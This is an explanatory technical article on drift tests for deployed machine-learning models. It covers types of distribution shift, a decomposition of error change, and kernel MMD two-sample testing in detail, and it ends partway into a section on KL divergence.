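# Drift tests that compare input distributions, and what they miss

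## What a drift test compares and what its user wants to know

A drift test statistically compares the inputs a machine-learning model receives in use with inputs from an earlier period, and raises an alarm when the two sets appear to come from different distributions. Drift tests typically monitor fraud and credit models at banks, risk scores in hospitals, and models that predict which customers will leave a service. Developers train such models on past cases, and the accuracy they measure on those cases carries over to new ones only if the new cases resemble the old and the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

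Drift testing is one part of monitoring AI systems after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They listed drift detection among the field's open challenges and described its best practices, and even its vocabulary, as nascent.

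### Why monitor the inputs at all

The obvious way to check a deployed model is to count its mistakes, but that requires the true outcomes, called labels, which tend to come late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only after an investigation, a customer's complaint or a chargeback. A customer counts as lost only after a stretch of inactivity, and a loan defaults months after the lender approved it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait between a decision and its label the "blind period", and puts it at days or weeks for card fraud and at months or years for some clinical predictions.

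Other labels cost money because a specialist has to produce them. Some never arrive. For example, a lender does not find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how much delayed labels can matter. It simulated the deterioration of a classifier on mental-health data, with an alarm set to go off when precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct) fell more than 5% below its starting level. With instant labels, the alarm went off shortly after the decline began. The simulation then delayed the labels by a week, a month or a year. At the delays that are realistic for mental-health outcomes, months to years, the alarm never went off before the simulation ended. This is one simulated case with a slow outcome, and a fraud team that gets labels after ten days is far better placed, but any alarm based on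 a model's errors has to wait for labels.

Inputs, unlike labels, are available as soon as the model runs, so engineers monitor them and treat a change as a warning about performance. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, methods based on error rates detect drops in performance directly but need labels, while methods based on distributions don't need labels but detect shifts that may not affect overall performance. Leest and colleagues describe the correlation between such input metrics and actual performance loss as weak.

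### The two samples and the test

A drift test compares two samples. The reference sample holds earlier inputs, usually from training or validation. Leest and colleagues take theirs from test data held out from training, or from an earlier period when the model performed acceptably, so that the labels and the error rate are known. The deployment sample holds inputs the model has received recently, say over the past week, usually without labels.

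The reference inputs come from a distribution p, and the deployment inputs come from a distribution q. A two-sample test checks whether the samples give good reason to reject the null hypothesis that p = q. Two samples from the same distribution will still differ by chance, so the test has to separate chance differences from real ones. It reduces both samples to a single number, the test statistic, which tends to be small when p = q and large otherwise. Maximum mean discrepancy, Kullback-Leibler divergence and the population stability index are all ways of computing such a number.

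The p-value (unrelated to the distribution p) is the probability of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The user chooses a threshold α in advance, often 0.05, and the test reports a difference when the p-value is at or below α. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation of a software library for these tests, notes that α is also the user's chosen false-alarm rate, which is the probability that the test reports a difference when the distributions are equal. Power is the probability that the test reports a difference when one exists.

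Suppose one group of customers makes up 20% of inputs, and the user tests only whether that share has changed, with 1,000 customers in each sample and α = 0.05. If the true share hasn't changed, the gap between the two sample shares has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, so the test raises an alarm when the gap exceeds roughly 3.5 points. If the true share rises to 25%, the test's power, or its chance of raising an alarm, is about 77%. With 200 customers in each sample, the gap has to reach about 8 points, and the test misses the same rise more than 75% of the time. With 100,000 in each sample, the test detects a rise from 20% to 20.5% about 80% of the time.

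If the samples were small, a test that detects no drift is weak evidence that nothing has changed. With enough data, a change of half a percentage point will produce a tiny p-value, so a tiny p-value does not mean the change is large. The p-value is also not the probability that the distributions are equal.

### Kinds of shift

Let X stand for the input and Y for the outcome. Their joint distribution factors as

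P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X),

where P(X) describes which inputs arrive and P(Y|X) describes how outcomes depend on them. Either factor can change, and the standard terms mostly record which one did.

Input shift is any change in P(X). For example, when a food-delivery company opens in a second city where trips are longer, its inputs shift, whether or not the relation between distance and lateness also changes.

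Covariate shift is the special case in which P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays fixed. For example, a hospital predicts falls from a patient's age. After a retirement home opens nearby, the hospital's patients are older on average, but an 80-year-old is as likely to fall as before.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) changes too. A streaming service raises its price, and customers with the same age and the same listening habits now cancel more often than they used to. The literature is not uniform here. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, reserve "concept drift" for the case in which P(X) stays the same, which makes it the mirror image of covariate shift. Seldon uses the broader meaning. ("Drift" and "shift" are interchangeable in most of this writing.)

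Label shift is defined with the other factorization, P(Y) P(X|Y). The frequencies of the outcomes change, while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. The usual example is a pneumonia outbreak, in which more people fall ill but the symptoms are the same as before. Suppose 90% of patients with pneumonia cough and 10% of other patients do. If 2% of patients have pneumonia, about 12% of all patients cough, and about 16% of those who cough have pneumonia. If an outbreak raises the share of patients with pneumonia to 10%, then 18% of all patients cough, and half of those who cough have pneumonia. P(X) and P(Y|X) have both changed, even though P(X|Y) has not. One event can therefore be label shift, input shift and concept shift at once, an overlap that Seldon's documentation also notes.

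Faults in the software that records the inputs can also change the input distribution. Leest and colleagues describe a model that predicts cancellations for a music service from each user's activity. If users listen less, recorded activity falls and more of them cancel. If a faulty database join fails to match some users with their listening records, the system fills in zeros, and recorded activity can fall in the same way even though nobody's behaviour has changed. A comparison of inputs alone cannot distinguish these two cases. The second is a concept shift in the recorded data, because the users with zero activity now include many active listeners who don't intend to leave.

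### How a change in error splits in two

None of these categories yet refers to the model's performance. To bring it in, let e(x) be the probability that the model errs on input x before the change, and e′(x) the same probability after it. The model itself stays as it was, so e can differ from e′ only because outcomes at x have changed. Overall error is the average of these probabilities over the inputs that arrive:

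error before = Σ p(x) e(x)

error after = Σ q(x) e′(x)

The sums run over all possible inputs x, and integrals replace them when the inputs are continuous. Subtract the first line from the second, then add and subtract Σ q(x) e(x), the error the model would make on the new inputs if outcomes still behaved as before. Regrouping gives

change in error = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] e(x) + Σ q(x) [e′(x) − e(x)].

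The first sum is the effect of the new mix of inputs at the old error rates, and the second is the effect of the new error rates on the new mix. Under covariate shift P(Y|X) is fixed, so e′ = e and the second sum is zero. If P(X) has not changed, the first sum is zero and any change in error comes from the second. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity for any measure of loss and labels its two parts covariate shift and outcome shift.

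An input test uses only samples from p and q. It can estimate features of q − p, but its calculation doesn't involve e or e′, no matter how sensitive the test is or how much data it has.

A small example makes the identity easier to handle. A company's customers fall into segments A, B and C, and everyone within a segment is alike, so that x takes just three values. Before any change the figures are these:

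| Segment | Share of inputs, p(x) | Error rate, e(x) | Contribution to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 2.5 points |
| B | 30% | 5% | 1.5 points |
| C | 20% | 25% | 5.0 points |
| All | 100% | | 9.0% |

Segment C supplies a fifth of the customers and more than half of the mistakes. The overall rate of 9% describes nobody in particular.

Now suppose that A shrinks to 40%, C grows to 30%, and the error rate in C rises from 25% to 35%. Overall error becomes 2 + 1.5 + 10.5 = 14%, an increase of 5 points. In the first sum, A contributes −0.10 × 5% and C contributes +0.10 × 25%, which comes to 2 points. The second sum is 0.30 × 10%, or 3 points. The data for a test on the segment shares would include the 10-point changes in share but none of the error rates.

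The split of 2 and 3 rests partly on a convention. Had the derivation added and subtracted Σ p(x) e′(x) instead, the new mix would have accounted for 3 points and the new error rates for 2. The total is the same, but one point belongs to both causes together, because the segment that grew is also the one that got worse. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, trace the method to the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa, who in 1955 split the difference between two groups' rates into a part due to their composition and a part due to their specific rates. She weighted each part by the average of the two groups, which here gives 2.5 points apiece, and she also offered a version with the joint effect as a third term. The choice of version hardly matters for understanding what an input test leaves out, but it matters more when someone has to decide whether the error increase came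 mainly from the customer mix or the model.

The identity also assumes that e(x) has a value wherever q(x) is positive. If a segment D appears that the company has never served, it has no earlier error rate. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, faced this problem with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. Trained on census data from West Virginia, it was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Testing whether the relation between traits and employment differs between the two states requires people of a kind found in both. So they train a second classifier to predict which state a person comes from, and give most weight to the people it cannot confidently assign to either state. Old and new error rates can be compared on that shared population, and two further terms account for the shifts from West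 Virginia's population to the shared one and from the shared one to Maryland's.

### The question the user has in mind

Someone who sets up a drift test usually wants to know whether the model still performs well, but the test compares p and q. Dolin and colleagues write a separate null hypothesis for each question. The first is that the data distributions before and after deployment are equal. The second is that the model's performance has dropped by no more than a tolerance τ, which the user chooses according to how large a drop would matter in practice. Testing the second hypothesis means evaluating the model against outcomes from after deployment, which are the labels that arrive late or not at all.

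Crossing the two questions gives four cases:

| | Error stays within tolerance | Error rises beyond tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs unchanged (q = p)** | Stable operation | Pure concept shift |
| **Inputs shifted (q ≠ p)** | Benign shift | Harmful shift |

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) calls the benign case "non-deteriorating shift". The rows refer to the true distributions, which nobody observes. A test can raise a false alarm when the inputs haven't changed, or miss a real shift because it has too little power, so a user who sees only the alarm can be wrong about the row as well as the column.

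## Comparing two samples with a kernel

In the example with segments A, B and C, two customers were either alike or different. Ages, payment amounts and images rarely match exactly, so comparing them calls for degrees of similarity. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that takes two inputs and returns a similarity score. For numerical inputs the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

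where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical inputs score 1. With σ = 1, inputs half a unit apart score 0.88, inputs one unit apart score 0.61, and inputs three units apart score 0.01.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) turns these scores into a distance between distributions. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, set out its theory and several tests built on it. Draw two inputs x and x′ independently from the reference distribution p, and two inputs y and y′ from the deployment distribution q. Then

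MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where E denotes the average over random draws. The first two terms measure similarity within each distribution and the third measures similarity between them. If p = q, the three averages are equal and MMD is zero.

The formula also works for segments, with a kernel that scores 1 for two customers in the same segment and 0 otherwise. Gretton and colleagues show that MMD² is then the sum of the squared changes in each segment's share. When A shrinks from 50% to 40% and C grows from 20% to 30%, MMD² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If B had grown by 10 points instead of C, MMD² would be the same. But if each segment's error rate stays the same, the first change raises the model's overall error from 9% to 11%, while the second leaves it at 9% because A and B have the same error rate.

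### Why it is a "maximum mean" discrepancy

The name MMD comes from an equivalent definition that compares averages. Any function f of the inputs, such as age or the square of a payment amount, has an average under p and an average under q. If the two averages differ for some f, the distributions differ. MMD is the largest such difference over a chosen set of functions.

The set has to be limited in two ways. If f could be arbitrarily large, multiplying it by ten would multiply the difference by ten, and there would be no maximum. And if f could be arbitrarily jagged, it could equal 1 at every reference input and 0 at every deployment input, which would make any two samples without shared values look completely different. MMD therefore uses smooth functions built from the kernel, of the form

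f(t) = Σ aᵢ k(zᵢ, t),

with any points zᵢ and weights aᵢ, together with the limits of such sums. The size of f is ‖f‖, where ‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ), and only functions with ‖f‖ ≤ 1 qualify. A kernel must make this double sum non-negative for every choice of points and weights. The resulting collection of functions is known as a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and k defines an inner product on it, so lengths and angles make sense for functions as they do for arrows.

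Finding the maximum takes one more object. The mean embedding of p is the function μ_p(t) = E k(x, t), the average similarity between a point t and an input drawn from p. For any f in the space, the average of f under p equals the inner product of f with μ_p. The difference between the two averages is therefore the inner product of f with μ_p − μ_q, which is largest when f points in the same direction as μ_p − μ_q. The maximum is the length of that difference:

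MMD = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖.

Squaring the length and multiplying out gives the three average similarities again.

Gretton and colleagues use the name "witness function" for the function that attains the maximum. It is proportional to μ_p − μ_q, so it is positive where the kernel-smoothed density of reference inputs is higher than that of deployment inputs, and negative where it is lower. After an alarm, a user can evaluate the witness function on the data and inspect the inputs with the most extreme values to see where the samples differ.

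Under covariate shift, the change in error is the difference between the averages of e(x) under q and under p. If e belongs to the function space, this change is at most ‖e‖ × MMD. Users seldom know ‖e‖, which depends on the model's errors and not on its inputs, so they usually can't turn an MMD value into a limit on lost accuracy.

Some kernels give an MMD of zero for distributions that differ. With k(x, y) = xy on the real line, MMD is the absolute difference in means, so the test cannot detect a change in spread alone. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot separate distributions with equal means and variances but different kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are). A kernel is characteristic if no two different distributions have the same mean embedding, in which case MMD is zero only when p = q. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and so is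 the Laplace kernel, which falls off exponentially with distance. Even with a characteristic kernel, the MMD between two different distributions may be too small to detect.

### Estimating MMD from two samples

Nobody observes p or q, so the test replaces the averages over distributions with averages over samples. With m reference inputs xᵢ and n deployment inputs yⱼ, the usual estimate is

MMD²ᵤ = Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / m(m − 1) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / n(n − 1) − 2 Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / mn.

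The first two sums leave out the similarity of each input to itself, which is always 1. Including it would make each sample look more tightly clustered than its distribution is. Leaving it out makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true MMD² over repeated sampling. The estimate can be negative, and often is when p = q.

For example, let the reference sample be X = {0, 0.5, 1} and the deployment sample Y = {2, 2.5, 3}, with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1. Six different distances occur among the fifteen pairs:

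| Distance | Similarity | Pairs within X | Pairs within Y | Pairs between X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.044 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average similarity** | | **0.791** | **0.791** | **0.196** |

The estimate is 0.791 + 0.791 − 2 × 0.196 = 1.19. Including each input's similarity to itself would raise it to 1.33.

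The estimate of 1.19 depends on the bandwidth of the Gaussian kernel. The same six numbers give 0.93 at σ = 1.5 and 0.0004 at σ = 100. The true MMD² cannot exceed 2 with this kernel, but comparing an estimate with that limit is not enough to judge whether it is large. The user also has to know how much the estimate varies when p = q.

### The permutation test

When p = q and the samples are large, the estimate follows a distribution with no simple closed form: an infinite weighted sum of chi-squared variables whose weights depend on the unknown p. Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds that hold for any p, but describe them as rather conservative. Permutation is now the usual method. If both samples come from one distribution, the labels "reference" and "deployment" are arbitrary, and shuffling them produces values of the statistic that are as likely as the observed one. Giacofci,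 Meynaoui and Podgorny (2026), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action*, describe the standard procedure, which runs as follows:

1. Choose the kernel, the false-alarm rate α and the number of shuffles B.
2. Compute MMD²ᵤ for the reference and deployment samples.
3. Pool all the inputs, shuffle them, and deal them into two groups of the original sizes m and n.
4. Compute MMD²ᵤ for the shuffled groups, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are B shuffled values.
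5. Count the shuffled values at least as large as the observed one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. This is the p-value, and the test reports a difference if it is at or below α.

Adding 1 counts the observed arrangement among the possible ones. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α for any sample size and any B. With B = 19, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, just low enough to reject at α = 0.05. More shuffles make the p-value vary less from run to run. With B = 999, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the similarities between inputs, so a program can compute them once and reuse them.

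Six inputs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, few enough to list them all. Swapping the groups leaves the statistic unchanged, so the 20 arrangements form 10 pairs. The observed split and its mirror image give 1.19, and the other nine pairs give values from −0.36 to 0.08. The p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, so a test at α = 0.05 does not detect a difference, even though the samples do not overlap. With four inputs in each group there are 70 arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

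The guarantee requires the inputs to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis. If the deployment sample holds fifty inputs from each of twenty customers, shuffling splits up each customer's inputs, so the test statistic varies less across shuffles than it would across new samples. The threshold is then too low, and the test raises too many false alarms.

Some kernel tests avoid shuffling by changing the statistic so that its distribution under p = q is approximately normal. One is cross-MMD, which splits the samples and compares the halves. Another averages MMD over small blocks of data. The approximation can fail in small samples. In the simulations in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025), both methods missed the intended 5% false-alarm rate when samples had 10 observations.

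### Choosing the bandwidth

A permutation test controls the false-alarm rate for any fixed kernel, so a poor kernel mostly reduces power. If the bandwidth σ is very small, all distinct inputs are dissimilar and only near-duplicates contribute. If σ is very large, all inputs are nearly equally similar. The Gaussian kernel is then close to 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²), which reduces MMD² to the squared difference in means divided by σ², so the test has hardly any power to detect a change that leaves the means unchanged.

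Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between inputs in the pooled sample, as a compromise between these extremes. For the six numbers above, the median of the fifteen distances is 1.5. The rule doesn't use the labels, so the bandwidth stays the same in every shuffle and the permutation test remains valid. Gretton and colleagues called the rule a heuristic and left the best choice of σ open. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, 2017) later compared the rule, in simple settings, with bandwidths chosen to maximise power.

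The median rule fails when the distributions differ at a much smaller scale than the typical distance between inputs. Suppose the inputs form ten equally common groups along a line, with centres 10 units apart. Each group has a standard deviation of 1 in the reference period and 1.5 in deployment. Most pairs of inputs come from different groups, so the median distance is about 30, and a kernel that wide gives almost the same score to every pair within a group. By a rough calculation, a test with σ = 1 has an even chance of detecting the change with 300 inputs in each sample, while a test with σ = 30 would need more than ten million.

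Aggregating over bandwidths avoids having to know the right scale. A user could run the test with ten bandwidths and raise an alarm if any of them reports a difference, but ten independent tests at α = 0.05 would raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. MMDAgg, from Schrab and colleagues, also rejects if any single-bandwidth test rejects, but at an adjusted cut-off that keeps the overall false-alarm rate at α. It resamples the data to estimate how strongly the tests agree, and when they agree closely the adjustment can be small. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), which develops another way of combining kernels, notes that such methods have the advantage of not needing data set aside to select the kernel. They do take more computation. For a comparison of tests, *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) ran MMDAgg with two separate sets of 1,999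 resamples and the single-bandwidth tests with 500 resamples each.

### Learning a kernel from the data

Sometimes no single bandwidth works well. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a dataset called Blob. Both distributions are mixtures of nine Gaussian clusters in the plane, with the same centres, but the clusters are all round in one distribution and vary in shape in the other. A Gaussian kernel treats all directions and regions alike, so even its best bandwidth is a compromise between clusters.

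Their alternative is to pass each input through a neural network φ first and measure similarity between the outputs:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] g(x, y),

where κ and g are simple kernels such as Gaussians and ε is a small positive number. The network allows similarity to depend on different features in different regions. The ε term keeps a portion of the ordinary kernel g, so that differences the network has discarded still count.

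Liu and colleagues train the network to maximise the test's power. When p and q differ and both samples contain a large number n of inputs, the estimate is approximately normal, with mean MMD² and standard deviation s/√n, where s depends on the distributions and the kernel. The threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard deviation. Power therefore depends mainly on √n × MMD²/s, and the best kernel is approximately the one with the largest MMD²/s. Maximising MMD² alone would be a mistake. For example, doubling every similarity score doubles both MMD² and s, which leaves the test unchanged.

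The choice of kernel now depends on which inputs are labelled reference and which deployment. If the same data were used to choose the kernel and run the test, the kernel would fit chance differences between the samples and the false-alarm rate would rise. Liu and colleagues therefore split both samples, train the kernel on one part, and run the permutation test on the other with the kernel fixed. In their experiments on simulated data, physics measurements and images, learned kernels outperformed simple ones. But inputs used for training are not available for the test, and with only a few dozen deployment inputs, this loss may outweigh the gain from a better kernel.

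The extra effort can pay off with images. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels measures whether two pictures have similar brightness at the same positions. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, write that this works reasonably well for pixel-level changes in small, aligned images such as handwritten digits. The same kernel would need huge samples to detect a change in what more complex photographs depict.

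A kernel can also be built to ignore differences that don't matter. Giacofci and colleagues mention heart recordings that look different only because the beats come earlier or later. They average a kernel over all the relevant transformations, so that recordings with the same shape count as similar whatever their timing, and the test responds only to other differences. This suits a monitor whose users can name a harmless variation in advance. It is risky if the deployed model is sensitive to timing, because the test would ignore changes that affect the model.

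### Unequal and very large samples

Reference samples are often much larger than deployment samples, because a week of traffic contains fewer inputs than years of training data. The estimate and the permutation test both work for unequal sizes, but Wei and colleagues explain that most of the theory for learning the kernel assumed equal sizes. Liu and colleagues trained the kernel on subsamples of equal size, which left data unused. Wei and colleagues derive how the estimate behaves for unequal sizes, even when one sample is vastly larger, and obtain a criterion for power that uses every input.

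Extra reference data help only up to a point. When p = q, the standard deviation of the estimate is approximately proportional to 1/m + 1/n. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, this sum is 0.002. Raising the reference sample to 100,000 inputs lowers the sum to 0.00101, which almost halves the noise, but no amount of reference data can lower it below 0.001. Reducing the noise further requires more deployment inputs.

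The estimate uses every pair of inputs, so computation grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 100,000 inputs contain about 20 billion pairs, and storing a full table of their similarities at eight bytes each would take 320 gigabytes. The simplest solution is to use a random subsample. Gretton and colleagues instead take two inputs at a time from each sample, compute an estimate from each set of four, and average the results. This takes time proportional to the number of inputs and almost no memory, but it leaves most pairs unused. When p = q, the average needs a million inputs per sample to match the variance of the full estimate with about 1,000. The averaging method makes sense when data are plentiful and computing time or memory is scarce.

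Random Fourier features are a compromise between the two. They rely on the fact that a Gaussian kernel is an average of cosines:

exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) = E cos(w · (x − y)),

where w is a random vector whose coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ. Draw D such vectors once and represent each input by the numbers cos(w · x) and sin(w · x) for every w, all divided by √D. The product of two such lists then approximates the kernel, and MMD² is approximately the squared distance between the average list in one sample and the average list in the other. With D = 1,000, the error in a single similarity score is typically around 0.02 or less. For two samples of 100,000 inputs, the method computes 200 million cosines and as many sines, in place of 20 billion similarities.

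The permutation test remains valid with these approximate scores, because each shuffle uses the same approximation. The test can lose power, however, because D random vectors cover only some of the ways two distributions can differ. The Nyström method approximates the kernel with a small set of representative inputs instead of random cosines. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) combines this method with a permutation test.

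### Classifier two-sample tests

The main alternative to a kernel test is to train a classifier to tell the samples apart. This test labels every reference input 0 and every deployment input 1, trains the classifier on part of the data, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If p = q, the inputs don't help predict the labels, so accuracy should be near 50% when the two classes are the same size. With 200 held-out inputs, the standard deviation of that accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points, so a test at α = 0.05 rejects p = q when accuracy exceeds roughly 56%. This classifier is separate from the deployed model, so its high accuracy indicates that the inputs have changed but not whether the deployed model is still accurate.

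Liu and colleagues credit Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2017) with the accuracy version of the test. It is practical because software for training classifiers exists for almost every kind of data. A random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined), for example, can handle tables that mix numbers and categories, for which a sensible distance is hard to define. The inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the deployment sample are also a good place to start an investigation.

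The two approaches are closely related. Liu and colleagues show that, for a classifier that assigns inputs according to whether a score f(x) is positive, the distance of its accuracy from 50% is an MMD. The kernel is ¼ when both inputs have positive scores and 0 otherwise. A weakness of accuracy is that an input barely over the boundary counts as much as one far from it. Comparing the average score in the two samples takes this distance into account, and is also an MMD, with kernel f(x) f(y).

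Liu and colleagues argue that learned kernels use the data more efficiently than classifier tests. A classifier test fixes its decision function on the training part and only applies it to the held-out part, whereas a learned kernel fixes only the features, so the witness function still adapts to the held-out inputs. Their experiments favoured learned kernels. Wei and colleagues also describe classifier tests as often less powerful, but note that these tests have no trouble with unequal sample sizes. A team with a good classifier for its data might reasonably accept some loss of power for a test it can set up quickly.

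### Which differences a kernel test can miss

With a characteristic kernel, the power of an MMD test against any fixed difference approaches 100% as the samples grow. However, no test has a guaranteed power at a given sample size against every possible difference. Gretton and colleagues prove this by constructing a distribution q that picks at random from a fixed set of values drawn from a continuous distribution p. If the set has 10,000 values, q is very different from p because it can produce only those values. But a sample of 100 from q contains no repeats about 61% of the time, and such a sample is indistinguishable from 100 fresh draws from p. Any claim about power therefore depends on an assumption about how the distributions differ.

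The number of input features, or dimension, matters for the same reason. Gretton and colleagues reported a toy example with Gaussian data in which power increased with dimension. That can happen when every added feature carries some of the difference. In deployment, a shift may affect one feature out of hundreds. Take d independent features with standard deviation 1, and suppose that the mean of one of them moves by 0.5. With the median bandwidth and a large d, the expected MMD² divided by its noise is approximately

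n × 0.5² / (2.8 √d).

With 100 features, a test at α = 0.05 needs about 300 inputs in each sample for 80% power. With 10,000 features it needs about 2,800, because the unaffected features add noise and no signal. If all d features moved by 0.5, the signal-to-noise ratio would instead grow in proportion to √d. Whether a given kernel test works in high dimensions therefore depends on how many features the shift affects.

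To find a minimax rate, statisticians fix a class of possible differences and a measure of their size, then ask how small a difference can be before every test misses some member of the class too often. A test is minimax optimal if it detects differences down to that limit, up to a constant factor. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur (2026), in *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing*, review when MMD tests are minimax optimal. Citing Kim and Schrab (2026), they report that the ordinary test is optimal when MMD itself measures the size of the difference. A test with a fixed kernel is not optimal when size is measured by the squared difference between the two probability densities, integrated over all inputs.

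This happens because a kernel smooths the data. Any difference between two densities can be broken into waves, from broad ones to fine ripples, and MMD² is a weighted sum of their squared heights. For a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, a wave of frequency w has a weight proportional to exp(−w²/2), so a wave of frequency 4 counts about 1,800 times less than an equally high wave of frequency 1. The weights are positive at every frequency, so the kernel is characteristic, but detecting fine differences takes enormous samples.

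One of the two known remedies is to shrink the bandwidth as the samples grow, so that the test gradually becomes sensitive to finer differences. The other, spectral regularization, keeps the kernel and corrects the weights. The data determine a set of basic patterns, each with a weight L in MMD², and the regularized test replaces L with L/(L + λ) for a small λ. With λ = 0.001, patterns with weights of 0.1 and 0.001 get new weights of 0.99 and 0.5, so the ratio between them falls from 100 to about 2. *Non-asymptotic two-sample kernel testing with the spectrally truncated normalized MMD* (2026) describes normalizing MMD in this way as the kernel version of Hotelling's classical T² test, which extends Student's t-test to several variables. Kernels can also be used to estimate f-divergences, a family that includes KL divergence, as in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026).

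Hagrass and Sriperumbudur show that both remedies satisfy the same condition: λ must be smaller than the kernel's weight at every frequency that matters for the difference in question. Shrinking the bandwidth raises the weights at high frequencies, and lowering λ reduces the weight required. In their analysis, lowering λ is enough for the Laplace kernel, whose weights fall slowly with frequency, provided the inputs are bounded or satisfy a similar condition. The Gaussian kernel's weights fall so quickly that λ would have to be too small to use with estimates from a sample, so the bandwidth has to shrink too.

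A regularized test has to estimate the patterns from inputs that it doesn't use for the comparison. When those inputs are taken from the two samples, the version with a shrinking bandwidth is proven to reach the optimal rate only if the difference between the densities is smooth enough relative to the dimension. Ordinary MMD with a shrinking bandwidth sets no inputs aside and reaches the optimal rate at any smoothness, but the right bandwidth depends on that smoothness, which users don't know. Aggregating tests over a grid of values largely solves this problem. MMDAgg aggregates over bandwidths, and Hagrass and Sriperumbudur aggregate over bandwidth and λ together. Both methods are optimal up to a very slowly growing factor.

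Even an optimal test can need far more data in high dimensions. For N inputs in total, d features and a difference of smoothness s, the smallest detectable squared difference shrinks in proportion to N^(−4s/(4s + d)). If s = 2, which roughly means that the difference has two well-behaved derivatives, halving the detectable squared difference takes about 2.2 times as much data with one feature, four times as much with eight, and nearly 12,000 times as much with a hundred. These figures are for the hardest differences to detect at that smoothness. A broad shift in the average of a few features is much easier to detect, and a fixed kernel with a wide bandwidth may detect it better than a test designed for fine-scale differences.

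Simulations also show that the best test depends on how the samples differ. Rolke (2026), in *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data*, compared many tests across many cases and found that each could do well on some and fail badly on others. For two samples of continuous data, he would choose MMD if he could use only one test. For more than two dimensions, he recommends adding two others: a test that counts how many of each input's five nearest neighbours come from the same sample, and the Biswas-Ghosh test, which is based on average distances. Anyone who runs all three has to correct the combined p-value, for the same reason that MMDAgg adjusts its cut-off.

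## Comparing two samples with information-theoretic measures

Kernel tests depend on how far apart the inputs are. Information-theoretic measures use only the probability of each kind of input, and they compare the two samples by the ratio of those probabilities. Suppose one segment grows from 1% to 3% of customers and another grows from 50% to 52%. With the segment kernel, both changes add the same amount to MMD². In the population stability index (PSI), which is popular in banking, the first change adds about 28 times as much as the second.

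### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over inputs from p, of the log ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

Logarithms here are natural. For continuous inputs, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. If the shares of segments A, B and C move from 50/30/20 to 20/60/20, it equals

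0.5 log(0.5/0.2) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.2) = 0.458 − 0.208 + 0 = 0.250.

If they move to 40/30/30 instead, it is 0.030.

These numbers measure how quickly evidence builds up. Suppose an analyst sees a series of customers and wants to know whether they come from 50/30/20 or from 20/60/20. Each customer in A multiplies the odds in favour of 50/30/20 by 2.5, each customer in B halves them, and customers in C don't affect them. If 50/30/20 is correct, the log of the odds rises by 0.25 per customer on average. After 20 customers it has typically risen by 5, or odds of about 150 to 1. Telling 50/30/20 from 40/30/30 with the same confidence takes about 160 customers.

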